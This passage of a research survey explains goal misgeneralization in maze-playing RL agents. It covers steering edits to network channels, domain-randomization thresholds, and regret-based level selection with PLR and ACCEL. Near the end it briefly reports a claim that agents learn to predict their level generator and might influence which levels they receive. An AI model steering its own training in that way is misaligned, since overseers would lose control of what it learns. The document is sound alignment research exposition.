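| Another direction, although the cheese is up | 0% | 4.4% |
| Another direction, with the corner up | 0.3% | 0.5% |

When channel 121 had a high sum, the agent moved up about as reliably in unfamiliar mazes as in familiar ones, but that move led somewhere different. Channel 73 showed nearly the same pattern for moves to the right.

The contrast is this large partly because the decision square tends to be closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the 5×5 region. *Localizing goal misgeneralization* did not control for these distances.

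To test whether the channel causes the upward moves, the study set it to zero and ran the agent in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 tiles with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent starts at the bottom left, so going up is often a mistake in these mazes. The share of runs that reached the cheese rose from about 40% to 52%. Only the edited agent found the cheese in 15.7% of the mazes, and only the original found it in 3.5%. The published figures for the four possible outcomes add up to 98%, but the missing 2% is too small to reverse the result.

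This is one of the few edits that helped the agent get the cheese, but it doesn't repair the agent's goal. The researchers chose the mazes because a tendency to go up would do harm there. If the cheese were at the top left, removing that tendency would probably make the agent worse at reaching it.

The direction signals are also spread over many channels. In the maze the study shows, setting sixteen important channels to zero changed the action probabilities considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. This is a crude test because some of those channels are never near zero in normal operation.

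The study proposes that each such component pushes for an action, and that the last layers add up the pushes. The agent would then go to the cheese if the total push towards it is greater than the push towards the corner. This fits the earlier finding that the agent's choice depends on several distances. The study also offers a guess about how the two pushes arose. The agent may have first learned to go to the corner and later begun to learn to go to the cheese, with no further pressure from training to remove the older habit once it got the cheese every time. Testing this would require examining copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

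### Registering the cheese and acting on it

The experiments show that the misgeneralizing agent can represent cheese far outside the region where it encountered cheese in training, and that this information influences its moves. Often the agent goes to the corner even when this information is present in its network.

A 2024 forum analysis of the same network supports this. It used probes, simple statistical models that predict a fact about the maze from the network's activations. In 15×15 mazes with no walls, probes predicted whether cheese was present with perfect accuracy from most layers, and at the layer with the eleven cheese channels, a single activation was enough. Yet the cheese changed the mouse's preferred direction only when the mouse was fairly near it. These mazes looked nothing like the training levels, so the exact distances may not apply to ordinary mazes.

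A probe shows only that the activations contain the information. The resampling and retargeting experiments are stronger evidence that the network uses it, because changing the activations changed the mouse's moves.

It is less clear whether the eleven channels are part of a goal. In their forum post, Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked why it wasn't just the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If you convince someone that the milk is on the table instead of in the fridge, they will go to the table, but you have not changed what they want.

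The team replied that by "motivation" they meant any part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place that normally contains the cheese. So a signal for the cheese's location is part of the motivation if later layers use it to move the mouse toward that location. Grietzer added that the channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which would be odd if they only recorded a location. The team's evidence for this was preliminary.

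The reader's description fits the published edits better. Moving a signal in channel 55 changes where the mouse heads, and subtracting the cheese vector mostly has the same effect as removing the cheese. Neither result shows where the network determines how much weight the cheese gets relative to the corner, which is the part that went wrong. The direction channels in the last layer may be closer to it, since the cheese and corner signals appear to combine there.

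The two most reliable edits, subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, both make the 5×5 agent less likely to pursue the intended goal. Adding the cheese vector would be the natural correction, but it has no effect on this agent. Retargeting can send the mouse to a chosen square, but someone first has to locate the cheese and aim the edit there. The team removed the cheese when measuring retargeting, so those results don't show whether a very strong signal at the cheese's real position would stop the agent from walking past it.

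The reader also doubted that changing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent, because the effects become harder to predict as the agent's plans become more complicated. The team agreed, and were more interested in learning how training produces an agent's motivations than in controlling advanced systems this way, although they later tried steering vectors in language models.

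Most of these results come from a single network. Turner also tried the cheese vector on the 14 agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with other goal regions. Before looking, he gave an 80% chance that it would clearly work in at least 7 of them, and it worked in nearly all. The fixed-corner agent had no cheese-seeking to remove, the 2×2 agent had too little for a clear result, and the effect in the 14×14 agent was less clean. Turner judged this from individual mazes and did not repeat the 100-maze measurement for each agent.

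The eleven channel numbers apply only to this network, because another training run could distribute the same information differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly found that it was arbitrary which colour channel their agents used to detect a target. The edit strengths were also chosen to work well, with +5.5 tuned on one maze and +1.0 selected because it increased retargeting. A stricter test would pick the channels by a fixed rule, set the strengths on one group of mazes and measure the results on another, for several networks trained from different random seeds.

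## Grid mazes with randomized fractions from 0.001% to 10%

The lowest nonzero randomized fraction in the CoinRun experiment was 2%. In the maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues varied how far the cheese could be from the corner, but not how often it moved. These experiments don't show what happens when levels with a moved goal are very rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, with fractions from 10% down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000. This appears to be the finest sweep of the randomized fraction so far.

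The team built small grid mazes instead of using Procgen's, which made it easier to customize how levels were generated and analysed. Ordinary training took about 40 minutes per agent, while Langosco and colleagues' agents each took about 30 hours on an older processor. The team mainly wanted to compare ordinary training with methods that choose levels by the agent's regret, but the results for ordinary training are also useful on their own.

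### The corner task

In *Cheese in the Corner*, a mouse moves through a maze of 13×13 tiles, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The level generator independently makes each tile a wall with 25% probability and starts the mouse on a random free tile. Unlike Procgen's mazes, these can contain loops, open areas and tiles that the mouse can't reach. They are also all the same size, so the corner is always in the same place in the agent's view.

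The agent receives three 15×15 grids of zeros and ones, which mark the walls, the mouse and the cheese, rather than an image. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode, and nothing for reaching the corner. An episode without cheese ends after 128 steps.

The team wrote two level generators. One always puts the cheese in the corner, and the other puts it on any free tile. If Λ_corner and Λ_random stand for the levels they produce, the training levels come from the mixture

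Λ_α = (1 − α) · Λ_corner + α · Λ_random.

The team varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and trained agents at α = 0 and α = 1 for comparison. All 256 test levels came from the second generator, so the cheese could be anywhere.

Ordinary training on a fixed mixture like this is called domain randomization. In each round of PPO, the program draws a new batch of 256 levels, the agent plays 128 steps in each, and the algorithm updates the network. A run of 200 million steps has about 6,100 rounds and uses about 1.56 million levels.

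### What makes a level distinguishing

Some levels from the second generator cannot teach the agent that the cheese matters. The study calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level cannot penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy goal optimally.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. With C = 0.5, for example, the shortfall must be more than half a point. The full term in the study is "possibly" distinguishing, because another policy that is optimal for the proxy goal might lose less. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns no return on the intended goal, while one that goes to the corner and then fetches the cheese earns some, though both are optimal for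 the corner goal.

When the cheese is in the corner, the level is non-distinguishing because the shortest route to the cheese is also the shortest route to the corner. A level is also non-distinguishing if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, wherever the cheese is, because every policy then gets zero reward. Walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of levels from the corner generator and about 7% of levels from the randomizing one. The corner is easier to block because it has only two neighbouring tiles, and both are walls about 6% of the time.

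The mouse can't reach the cheese in some randomized levels, so the randomized fraction α slightly overstates the share of useful levels. At α = 10%, about 9.3% of all training levels have randomly placed cheese that the mouse can reach. Even an ideal agent can't get a perfect test score, so the team used the agents trained at α = 100% as the benchmark for a good result.

### Where the corner goal gives way

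Under domain randomization, agents in the corner task kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of the training levels came from the randomizing generator. The team tested no fractions between 10% and 100%. They describe the threshold as approximate and give the scores only in plots.

The table shows how many randomized levels an agent would encounter in 200 million steps, along with the outcome in this task and in *Cheese on a Dish*, where the proxy goal is an object instead of a place.

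| Randomized fraction (α) | Randomized levels per batch, on average | Randomized levels in the whole run | Corner task | Dish task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 16 | Misgeneralizes | Misgeneralizes |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 156 | Misgeneralizes | Misgeneralizes |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,560 | Misgeneralizes | Misgeneralizes |
| 1% | 2.6 | 15,600 | Misgeneralizes | Mostly corrected |
| 10% | 26 | 156,000 | Mostly corrected | Mostly corrected |

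The team checked whether the low scores came from pursuing the corner or from incompetence. In levels with cheese in the corner, all the agents scored well, whatever their randomized fraction. In the randomized levels, the team also scored the agents on the proxy goal, giving a reward of 1 the first time the mouse reached the corner. Agents that scored badly on the cheese scored well on this measure, so they could still navigate unfamiliar mazes but went to the corner instead of the cheese.

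This check rules out general incompetence, but it does not show that a corner-seeking agent was capable of reaching the cheese. An agent trained with the cheese nearly always at the top left has had little practice finding routes down and to the right. The agents trained at α = 1 show that the network can learn those routes, but an agent trained at α = 0.1% may not have learned them. The same doubt applies to CoinRun agents that never had to turn back for a coin.

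The average also doesn't show where in the maze an agent succeeds. The team made 122 copies of one maze, with the same starting tile but the cheese on a different free tile in each. For each training setting, they ran an agent in all 122 copies and made a map of the maze, colouring each tile by the return the agent got when the cheese was there. As the randomized fraction rose, agents generally reached the cheese from a larger share of the tiles. Some maps still had places where the agent failed to get the cheese, which the team calls "blind spots".

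An agent can respond to cheese in part of the maze and go to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, much as the 5×5 agent did in the Procgen mazes. Raising the randomized fraction from 1% to 10% therefore does not simply replace one goal with another. The maps come from a single wall layout and one training run per setting, so little can be concluded from exactly where the agents ignore the cheese.

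A third task, *Keys and Chests*, had a similar threshold. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was nearly always worthwhile. The other levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents trained for 400 million steps misgeneralized unless these levels made up about 10% of training. The team checked for the proxy goal less directly here, by counting the keys the agent was carrying. An agent that carries more than three keys when there are only three chests has probably collected keys for their own sake.

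### An easier case, with cheese on a dish

In most training levels of *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese and a dish are on the same random tile. In the randomized levels, they are on separate random tiles. Only the cheese earns a reward, but reaching either object ends the episode. An agent that has learned to go to the dish will therefore miss the cheese when the two are apart, unless it runs into the cheese on the way.

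Randomizing about 1% of levels was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization here, a tenth of the share that the corner task needed. The study does not explain the difference, but there are two plausible reasons, neither of which has been tested. First, the dish agent already has to travel to every part of the maze in ordinary training, so when the cheese and dish are in different places, it needs to learn only which one to go to. The corner agent may also need to learn new routes. Second, a mouse can still look for the cheese after reaching the corner, but not after reaching the dish.

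The threshold also depends on how the dish appears in the agent's input. In the main experiment, one grid marked the position of the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. The extra copies add no information. The team included them to make the dish the more attractive target, because the two objects would otherwise have been interchangeable in the ordinary levels.

Agents trained with a single dish grid were somewhat robust even at small randomized fractions, but with more copies of the grid, domain randomization became much more prone to misgeneralization. This is likely because the network's first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. All six dish grids are active on the same tile, so training adjusts their weights in the same direction, and the combined response to the dish can grow faster than the response to the cheese.

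With a single dish grid, nothing in the input or the reward distinguishes the cheese from the dish at α = 0. Averaged over many training runs, agents should therefore reach each object first equally often, and so get the cheese in up to half of the levels where the two are separate. Some of the apparent robustness at small fractions could come from this symmetry rather than from what agents learned from the rare levels.

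Brown and Young found that the input had a similar effect in their mazes with coloured shapes. When agents were trained to reach one object, its shape tended to influence their later choices more than its colour did. Of all the features, the cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest. The agents had encountered the target's colour and shape together in every episode, so frequency of exposure can't explain the difference.

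### Longer training

The team also tested whether more training could make up for a small randomized fraction. In the dish task, they extended domain randomization from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps, with three training runs per setting, and tested the agents every 100 million steps. At α = 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower fractions, the extra training helped less and less, and the agents kept misgeneralizing.

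These results could mean that the number of randomized levels matters more than their share. A run of 1.5 billion steps at 0.1% includes about 11,700 randomized levels, close to the 15,600 in the successful run of 200 million steps at 1%. At 0.01%, even the longest run includes only about 1,170, fewer than the 1,560 in the failed run of 200 million steps at 0.1%. So all of these outcomes would be consistent with training in the dish task needing several thousand randomized levels, whatever their share.

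But this interpretation was made after seeing the results and rests on only a few settings. Longer training also gives the agent more time on ordinary levels and more updates to its network, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of randomized levels. The team did not extend training in the corner task, where 15,600 randomized levels were not enough, so it is unknown whether an agent at α = 1% would have learned to go for the cheese after another billion steps.

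### Moving the cheese only near the corner

In another version of the corner task, the randomized levels placed the cheese only within a c×c region at the top left. A 1×1 region would keep it in the corner, and a 13×13 region would cover the whole maze. The team then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with domain randomization scored low for every region size.

This result gives little evidence about how large the region would need to be in a better mixture. At 13×13, the restricted generator is the same as the unrestricted one, and the agents still scored badly. The randomized fraction must therefore have been too small to correct the goal even when the cheese could be anywhere, so the experiment couldn't show whether a smaller region would prevent the correction.

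Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese within the region in every training maze, and DeepMind trained its CoinRun agents with the coin short of the end in about two-thirds of levels. The agents in this version encountered such small movements much less often, which appears to be the harder condition. An experiment that varied both the region and the fraction, up to 100%, would show how far one can compensate for the other.

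### Why training can tolerate a few failures

The study also proves (Theorem 1) that a correct reward may fail to rule out the proxy goal when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare. The proof assumes that real training stops before it finds the best possible policy.

In the theorem, rewards are scaled so that every return lies between 0 and 1, and training ends with a policy whose average return is within ε of the best that any policy can get on the training mixture. A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the C-distinguishing share is β, which is larger than α. If α ≤ ε, then at least one policy meets the training standard but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and loses more than βC on the intended goal there.

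The proof constructs such a policy. In every level, let it do something optimal for the proxy goal, and in the distinguishing levels, let it choose the behaviour that costs more than C. Write V_n for the average return on non-distinguishing levels and V_d for the average on distinguishing ones. On the non-distinguishing levels, this policy does as well as the best policy, by definition. On the distinguishing levels, it gets at least 0. Its average return in training is therefore

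V(proxy) = (1 − α) · V_n(best) + α · V_d(proxy)
 ≥ (1 − α) · V_n(best)
 = V* − α · V_d(best)
 ≥ V* − α.

The last step holds because no return is greater than 1. The policy falls short of the best return by at most α, so it is within ε of the best whenever α ≤ ε. In deployment, it again loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

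Suppose ε = 0.02 and the best policy averages 0.9 in both kinds of level. Suppose also that a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.9 when the cheese is there and 0 when it is elsewhere. With α = 1%, this mouse averages 0.891 in training, which is 0.009 below the best policy. With α = 2%, it averages 0.882, or 0.018 below. Both shortfalls are smaller than ε, so training could stop with a corner-seeking mouse in either case. With α = 10%, the mouse averages 0.81, and the shortfall of 0.09 is too large. If the cheese is away from the corner in every deployment level, the corner-seeking mouse scores 0.9 below the best policy there.

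The condition α ≤ ε is enough to allow a misgeneralizing policy, but a larger α does not guarantee that training excludes one. The bound assumes that a policy pursuing the proxy might lose a whole point in each distinguishing level. If the mouse runs into the cheese often enough to lose only 0.2 on average in those levels, it loses 0.02 overall at α = 10% and still passes.

At α = 0, the theorem applies even to perfect training (ε = 0), because no training level penalizes the proxy. With any positive α, a perfectly optimal policy must do as well as possible in every level that could occur in training, including the rare ones. In theory, then, even a tiny randomized fraction is enough, and rarity is a problem only because training is imperfect. The longer runs in the dish task fit this qualitatively, since more training should reduce ε.

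The theorem establishes only that a bad policy can pass. A policy that always goes to the cheese also passes, with a higher return, and the theorem does not determine which of the two PPO will find. The team states that it did not model the inductive biases that would decide this. The experiment with the dish grids shows that these biases have a large effect. Adding copies of the dish to the input made the agents much more likely to learn the wrong goal, even though it changed neither the randomized fraction nor the return of any behaviour, so the calculation above stays the same for a given ε.

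For the same reason, the 10% threshold is not a measurement of ε. Predicting a threshold would require knowing how close training gets to the optimum and which policies it tends to reach on the way, and the theorem provides neither.

### Comparing 2% in CoinRun with 10% in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the earlier CoinRun result as showing that a fraction of 2% prevents goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues claimed only that it greatly improved goal generalization. The difference matters when comparing the two thresholds, because a partial improvement could count as a success in one study and as continuing misgeneralization in the other. The maps of cheese positions suggest that the maze agents also improved gradually as the fraction rose.

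| | CoinRun | *Cheese in the Corner* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction that largely corrected the goal | 2%, the lowest nonzero fraction reported | About 10% |
| Agent's input | A 64×64 colour picture of part of the level | Three 15×15 grids of zeros and ones showing the whole maze |
| Training levels | 100,000, used repeatedly | About 1.56 million, drawn fresh for each batch |
| Length of training | 200 million steps | 200 million steps |
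| Measure | How often the agent reaches the end without the coin | Average return with the cheese anywhere |

The mazes needed a higher fraction than CoinRun, but not because the agents saw too few different examples. At α = 1%, a maze agent encountered about 15,600 levels with randomly placed cheese and still went to the corner. That is nearly eight times the roughly 2,000 levels with randomly placed coins that a CoinRun agent had at α = 2%.

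The comparison changes when we count steps. The 15,600 mazes supplied 128 steps each, or about 2 million in total. The CoinRun episodes with randomly placed coins supplied about 4 million, based on the earlier estimate of 40,000 episodes at 100 steps each. The CoinRun agent therefore had fewer distinct examples but probably spent more steps in them. The maze agent still needed more steps at its threshold, which was 10% of 200 million, or 20 million.

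The gap may be smaller still early in training, when the agent is learning which goal to pursue. By the earlier estimate, randomized levels could make up about 17% of a CoinRun agent's early experience at α = 2%, though the agent probably learns little from many of those steps. In the mazes, each level gets exactly 128 steps whether or not the mouse finds the cheese, so when 10% of levels are randomized, they make up 10% of the experience.

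The games may also differ in how easily an agent following the proxy reaches the real goal by chance. A CoinRun character that runs right often passes close to the coin and may need only one extra jump to collect it. A mouse heading for the corner may need a long series of correct turns to reach cheese on the other side of the maze. This difference matters because PPO can strengthen only actions that the agent has tried.

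The training settings made the agent less likely to reach the cheese by accident in the mazes. Both teams added a small bonus for spreading out the action probabilities, which encourages the agent to try different moves. The bonus was 0.01 in CoinRun and 0.001 in the two cheese tasks. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also ten times lower in the mazes. Either setting could have slowed the agent's shift from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese.

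None of these explanations has been tested. The input, the supply of levels, the measure of success and the training settings all differ between the two studies, so their results can't show which one accounts for the gap. Training CoinRun agents on fresh levels, with fractions below 2% and the same measure as in the mazes, would remove several of these differences.

Both studies mixed in the randomized levels from the start, so neither tested whether their timing matters. Brown and Young found that when two successive targets shared a colour or shape, reversing their order could significantly change which objects an agent preferred at the end, even though the total training on each target was the same. They connect this to gradient starvation, in which a feature that already predicts success leaves little pressure to learn another. The 10% figure may therefore not hold for an agent that has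 already learned to go to the corner.

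## Choosing training levels by the agent's regret

In the grid mazes, domain randomization supplied levels with moved cheese at the same low rate, however badly the agent did in them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares domain randomization with methods that adjust this rate during training. These methods estimate how far the agent falls short of the best possible result in each level and train it more often on the levels with the largest shortfall. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst where the cheese has moved, so it should get more of those levels until it learns to go to the cheese.

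The shortfall is the agent's regret. If V(π; θ) is the return that policy π can expect in level θ, its regret there is

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the first term is the return of the best policy for that level. In *Cheese in the Corner*, a mouse that reaches the cheese in d steps gets a discounted return of 0.999^(d−1). Suppose the mouse starts 12 steps from the corner and has learned to walk there and stay. The table gives its regret for three positions of the cheese.

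| Position of the cheese | Best possible return | This mouse's return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the corner, 12 steps away | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0 |
| 15 steps away, off the route to the corner | 0.986 | 0 | 0.986 |
| Behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse gets nothing in the last two levels, but regret is high only where it could have done better.

A mouse that goes to the corner first and then walks another 20 steps to the cheese would get 0.969 in the middle level, a regret of only 0.017. Selecting levels by regret therefore puts strong pressure on an agent that never fetches the cheese but very little on one that fetches it late.

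### Minimax expected regret

Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return on a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax expected regret, a criterion that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, judges each policy by the mixture that is worst for it. The aim is to find the policy π that minimizes

max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ can be any distribution of levels and G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret on it. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst distribution can consist of a single level, the one where the policy has the most regret. For a mouse that always stays in the corner, this could be a level with the cheese right next to its starting tile, on the side away from the corner. Its regret there is 1, the highest possible.

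Theorem 2 in the study states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it meets there. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy sees the whole level, so in principle one policy can act optimally in every level. That policy has no regret anywhere, and the minimum worst-case regret is therefore 0.
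2. A policy within ε of this minimum has an average regret of at most ε on its worst distribution, and so at most ε on every other distribution, including the one in deployment.
3. Average regret on a distribution is the best achievable average return minus the policy's own. A regret of at most ε therefore means a return within ε of the best.

This argument does not depend on the randomized fraction α. A corner-seeking mouse can pass the average-return standard when levels with moved cheese are rare. Minimax expected regret rules it out however rare those levels are, because its worst-case regret is 1.

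The theorem assumes that the level chooser finds the worst distribution exactly. If the regret on the distribution it finds is up to η below the maximum, the bound loosens to ε + η. The study also proves a converse. A policy that comes within ε of the best return on every distribution must be within ε of the minimum worst-case regret. Anyone who wants a guarantee against all shifts in the mix of levels therefore needs such a policy, whatever method they use to find it.

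The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun. Two levels might look the same at first but require opposite moves, so any policy will have some regret in at least one of them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make learning stagnate. The chooser keeps selecting the levels with the highest regret, even when the agent can't reduce it any further and could still improve on other levels. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, lets the agent keep learning past that point. The grid mazes don't have this problem because the agent sees the whole level.

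### Replaying and editing levels

The two algorithms in the study come from unsupervised environment design, in which a program adapts the training levels to the agent. Researchers had developed such methods to speed up learning and make skills more robust. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether these methods also correct the agent's goals.

Prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. The study uses a version in which the agent learns only from stored levels. Training alternates at random between two kinds of round, with about two generating rounds for every replay round:

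1. In a generating round, the program draws 256 new levels from the training mixture. The agent plays 128 steps in each, and the program estimates its regret. The network does not change. New levels with high regret replace stored levels with lower regret.
2. In a replay round, the program picks 256 levels from the store, favouring those with the highest estimated regret and, to a small extent, those it has not replayed recently. The agent plays them, PPO updates the network, and the program updates the regret estimates.

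As the agent improves in a level, its regret there falls, and the level eventually loses its place to one the agent handles worse.

This algorithm can replay a useful level but can't make another like it. ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds this ability. It alternates evenly between generating and replaying levels, and follows each replay round with an editing round. In the editing round, it copies the levels it has just replayed and makes 12 small random changes to each copy, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting tile. The agent plays the edited levels, and ACCEL stores those with high regret.

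In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese. Editing a level with cheese in the corner could therefore produce only more levels with cheese in the corner, while editing a single level with cheese elsewhere could produce many variants with the cheese in the same unusual place.

Both algorithms need extra play to estimate regret, so a run in the cheese tasks took about 80 minutes instead of 40. Every method used the same number of steps to update the network, but the settings above imply that agents trained with level selection played about three times as many steps in total.

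### Two estimates of regret

To calculate regret, the program has to know the best possible return in a level. The team tried two ways of getting it.

The practical estimate subtracts the current policy's average return in a level from the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. It requires no knowledge of the game, but it depends on luck. In the level above with the cheese 15 steps away, an agent that has never reached the cheese has a best return and a current return of 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is 0.986. If the agent once reached the cheese by chance after 30 steps and now misses it every time, the estimate is 0.971. The program can therefore identify a level as useful only after the agent has succeeded there at least once.

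The other estimate uses the exact maximum return in place of the agent's best return. In the cheese tasks, a standard graph algorithm finds the shortest path to the cheese, and the path's length determines the maximum return. The team included this method to simulate a better regret estimate than current methods can provide. Its results show what level selection could achieve with exact maximum returns, which programs can rarely calculate outside small games.

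### What selection achieved in the cheese tasks

At α = 1% in *Cheese in the Corner*, both algorithms corrected the goal with either estimate, and some combinations also worked at lower fractions. Domain randomization needed about 10%. ACCEL with the exact solver was the most robust. It prevented goal misgeneralization in all three tasks at every positive fraction tested, down to one level in 100,000. Prioritized level replay with the practical estimate was the least robust overall.

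To check that the methods worked for the expected reason, the team recorded what share of the selected levels were distinguishing ones. In both cheese tasks, every method selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the training mixture. The share fell as α fell, though the study reports it only in plots.

The rarity of levels with randomly placed cheese still matters. With two generating rounds for each replay round, prioritized level replay draws about 3.1 million levels in a run of 200 million training steps. The table estimates how many of these would have randomly placed cheese and how much of the store they could fill if the program kept them all.

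| Randomized fraction (α) | Randomized levels drawn in the whole run | Largest possible share of the store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 31,000 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 3,100 | 76% |
| 0.01% | 310 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 31 | 0.8% |

These shares apply only at the end of the run, when it is late to correct a goal. The share among replayed levels could be higher, because replay selects high-regret levels more often. At α = 1%, about 13% of the run would be enough to fill the store. At α = 0.001%, ACCEL draws only about 16 randomized levels, but it can copy and vary each one, which probably explains why it still worked at that rate with the exact solver.

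Extra play does not seem to explain the selection methods' advantage over domain randomization, at least in *Cheese on a Dish*. At the lowest fractions in that task, domain randomization with 1.5 billion training steps did worse than most of the selection methods with 200 million. The team did not make this comparison in the corner task.

Level selection also held up better than domain randomization when the team added copies of the dish to the agent's input. The selection methods performed about as well as before and selected nearly the same share of distinguishing levels. An agent drawn more strongly to the dish still misses the cheese in levels where the two are apart, so those levels still have high regret.

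The selection methods again chose the rare levels more often than chance when the cheese in those levels was moved only within a small region near the corner. In some cases, the agents then went for cheese anywhere in the maze.

On the team's maps of cheese positions, agents trained with more advanced methods reached the cheese in more places, but some still failed to reach it in certain positions.

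### Thresholds and the case of α = 0

Every method except ACCEL with the exact solver had a fraction below which its agents misgeneralized. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because the theorem assumes a chooser that can use any level in the game, while the real programs mostly depend on the levels the generator gives them. At α = 0, prioritized level replay never receives a level with moved cheese, and neither does ACCEL if its edits don't move the cheese.

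The team tested three other versions of ACCEL to find out how much depends on the edits.

| Version | What the 12 edits do to the cheese | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity (main experiments) | Leave it where it is | Works at low positive fractions with the exact solver |
| Constant | The last edit puts it on a random tile with probability α, and otherwise in the corner | Less robust than identity |
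| Binomial | Each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of moving it by the same rule | Between identity and constant |
| Unrestricted | The last edit always puts it on a random tile | Works even at α = 0 |

Under the constant version at α = 1%, a copy of a moved-cheese level has a 99% chance of having its cheese back in the corner. The program can therefore keep the useful levels it finds but can rarely produce more by copying them. In the binomial version, about 35% of copies undergo no such edit, which fits that version's intermediate results.

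The unrestricted version succeeded at α = 0 with both regret estimates because the programmers had given it an operation that moves the cheese. This is better described as a second source of randomized levels than as a correction that works without them. In the published CoinRun, every level has its coin at the end, so replaying levels by regret could not have shown the agent a coin anywhere else.

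### Keys and Chests

In *Keys and Chests*, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests, so an agent that collects too many keys is unlikely to open the chests quickly by chance. Its best return so far then underestimates the best possible return, so the level's estimated regret is low. Ordinary levels have 10 chests, so a lucky high return is more likely, which can make their estimated regret higher by comparison.

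With this estimate, the programs did not select distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the mixture. ACCEL did even worse than prioritized level replay. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage because it could generate more of whatever levels the biased estimate favoured.

ACCEL with the exact solver did well in the same task, so the estimate appears to be the problem. But the solver is much more complicated here than in the cheese tasks. For a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, it computes the return of 21,600 sequences, which combine 6 orders for the keys, 720 ordered choices of three chests and 5 ways of alternating between keys and chests. This is feasible in a 13×13 maze with a known map, but the number of sequences grows very quickly with more objects.

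The team suggests estimating regret by training a separate network to find the best return or by using the critic's predictions. Other researchers have since worked on estimating regret, though not to correct misgeneralized goals. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) argues that current approximations do not reliably identify the hardest levels, especially in larger environments. *SPADE* (2026) trains language models in environments designed by another copy of the model. It estimates regret as the model's return with a written hint minus its return without one, so the designer needs neither an exact solver nor a lucky success by the agent. This requires good hints, and with smaller models, hints sometimes misled the agent and made the estimated regret negative.

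Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because those systems should be better at finding or constructing levels with high regret. *Keys and Chests* gives reason for caution, since a more powerful level chooser helped there only when it had an accurate measure of regret. Shrivastava (2026) claims on a personal research page that agents trained with five environment-design methods learn to predict the process that generates their levels. An agent that understood this process might influence which levels it gets. This is one researcher's account of current work, and the maze experiments contain no evidence of such behaviour.

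### Why low return is a poor substitute

Selecting the levels where the agent scores lowest, without considering the best possible return, would include levels that can't be solved. This rule would select levels where a corner-seeking mouse scores 0 because the cheese is elsewhere, but it would also select levels where walls cut off the cheese and every policy scores 0, however much it is trained.

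In theory, this makes the criterion useless in these mazes. If every policy gets a return of 0 on the worst level, all policies have the same worst-case return, so even a mouse that always goes to the corner counts as optimal. The team proves a more general version of this result for environments where the best possible return varies between levels.

They also tested it by replacing the regret estimate with the negative of the agent's return in prioritized level replay and two versions of ACCEL. In *Cheese in the Corner*, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the stored levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the levels from the corner generator. The share fell to around 50% at one extreme, which the paper gives as α = 0, although its explanation fits α = 1.

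The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels, which is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. The team attributes this to the agents rarely receiving any reward, which left them nothing to learn from. The regret-based methods quickly removed unsolvable mazes from their stored levels.

### What the designers still have to provide

Selecting levels by regret requires less foresight from designers than randomizing the goal's position. They don't have to identify the proxy goal or label the levels that expose it, because the method finds those levels from the agent's failures.

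But the designers still need a generator or a set of edits that can produce such levels. If the generator varies only the walls and never moves the cheese, the program cannot find a level where "go to the corner" fails.

The reward must also be correct in the rare levels. Suppose a programming error rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. A corner-seeking mouse would then have little or no measured regret in those levels, so regret would not lead the program to select them. If the error instead rewarded the mouse for reaching some third object whenever the cheese was away from the corner, the program would select those levels often and train the mouse to pursue that object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often unreliable in unusual situations and leave this problem to future work.

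## Correcting the goal without rewarded randomized levels

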